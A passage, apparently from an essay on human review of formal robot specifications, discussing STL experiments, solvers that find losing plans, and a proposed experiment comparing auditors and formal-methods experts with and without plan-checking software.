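The solver would return one of the twelve losing plans for the G[0,4] version and prove that the G[0,5] version has none. It would need a second search to check that at least one plan satisfies the specification. In both STL experiments, the rules of the game were precise and the maps were small, so a computer could have answered every question that participants found difficult.

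In practice, usually only part of what people intend can be written as a formula. "Never touch the person" can be, if the robot can measure distance reliably, and a solver can then search for violations. But "don't startle the person" is much harder to define, and only a person can judge whether a given movement violates it. For such intentions, software can at best choose good cases for a person to judge, and the result depends on whether those cases include one that reveals a problem.

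### Would trained exception-finders do better?

Another approach is to choose different reviewers rather than change what they see. Hurley and colleagues propose recruiting lawyers and forensic accountants. They also suggest training or prompting ordinary reviewers to look for exceptions, which would be cheaper. Neither idea appears to have been tested.

A fair experiment would have to separate the habit of looking for exceptions from the ability to work them out. An auditor may ask whether the robot could lose on the way to its goal, but fail to calculate that it has just enough time to return from cell −2. Researchers could give auditors and formal methods experts the same specifications, ask everyone for a losing plan, and let half of each group use software that checks their plans. If auditors found more losing plans only when they had the software, it would mean they had the right suspicions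 but needed help with the logic.
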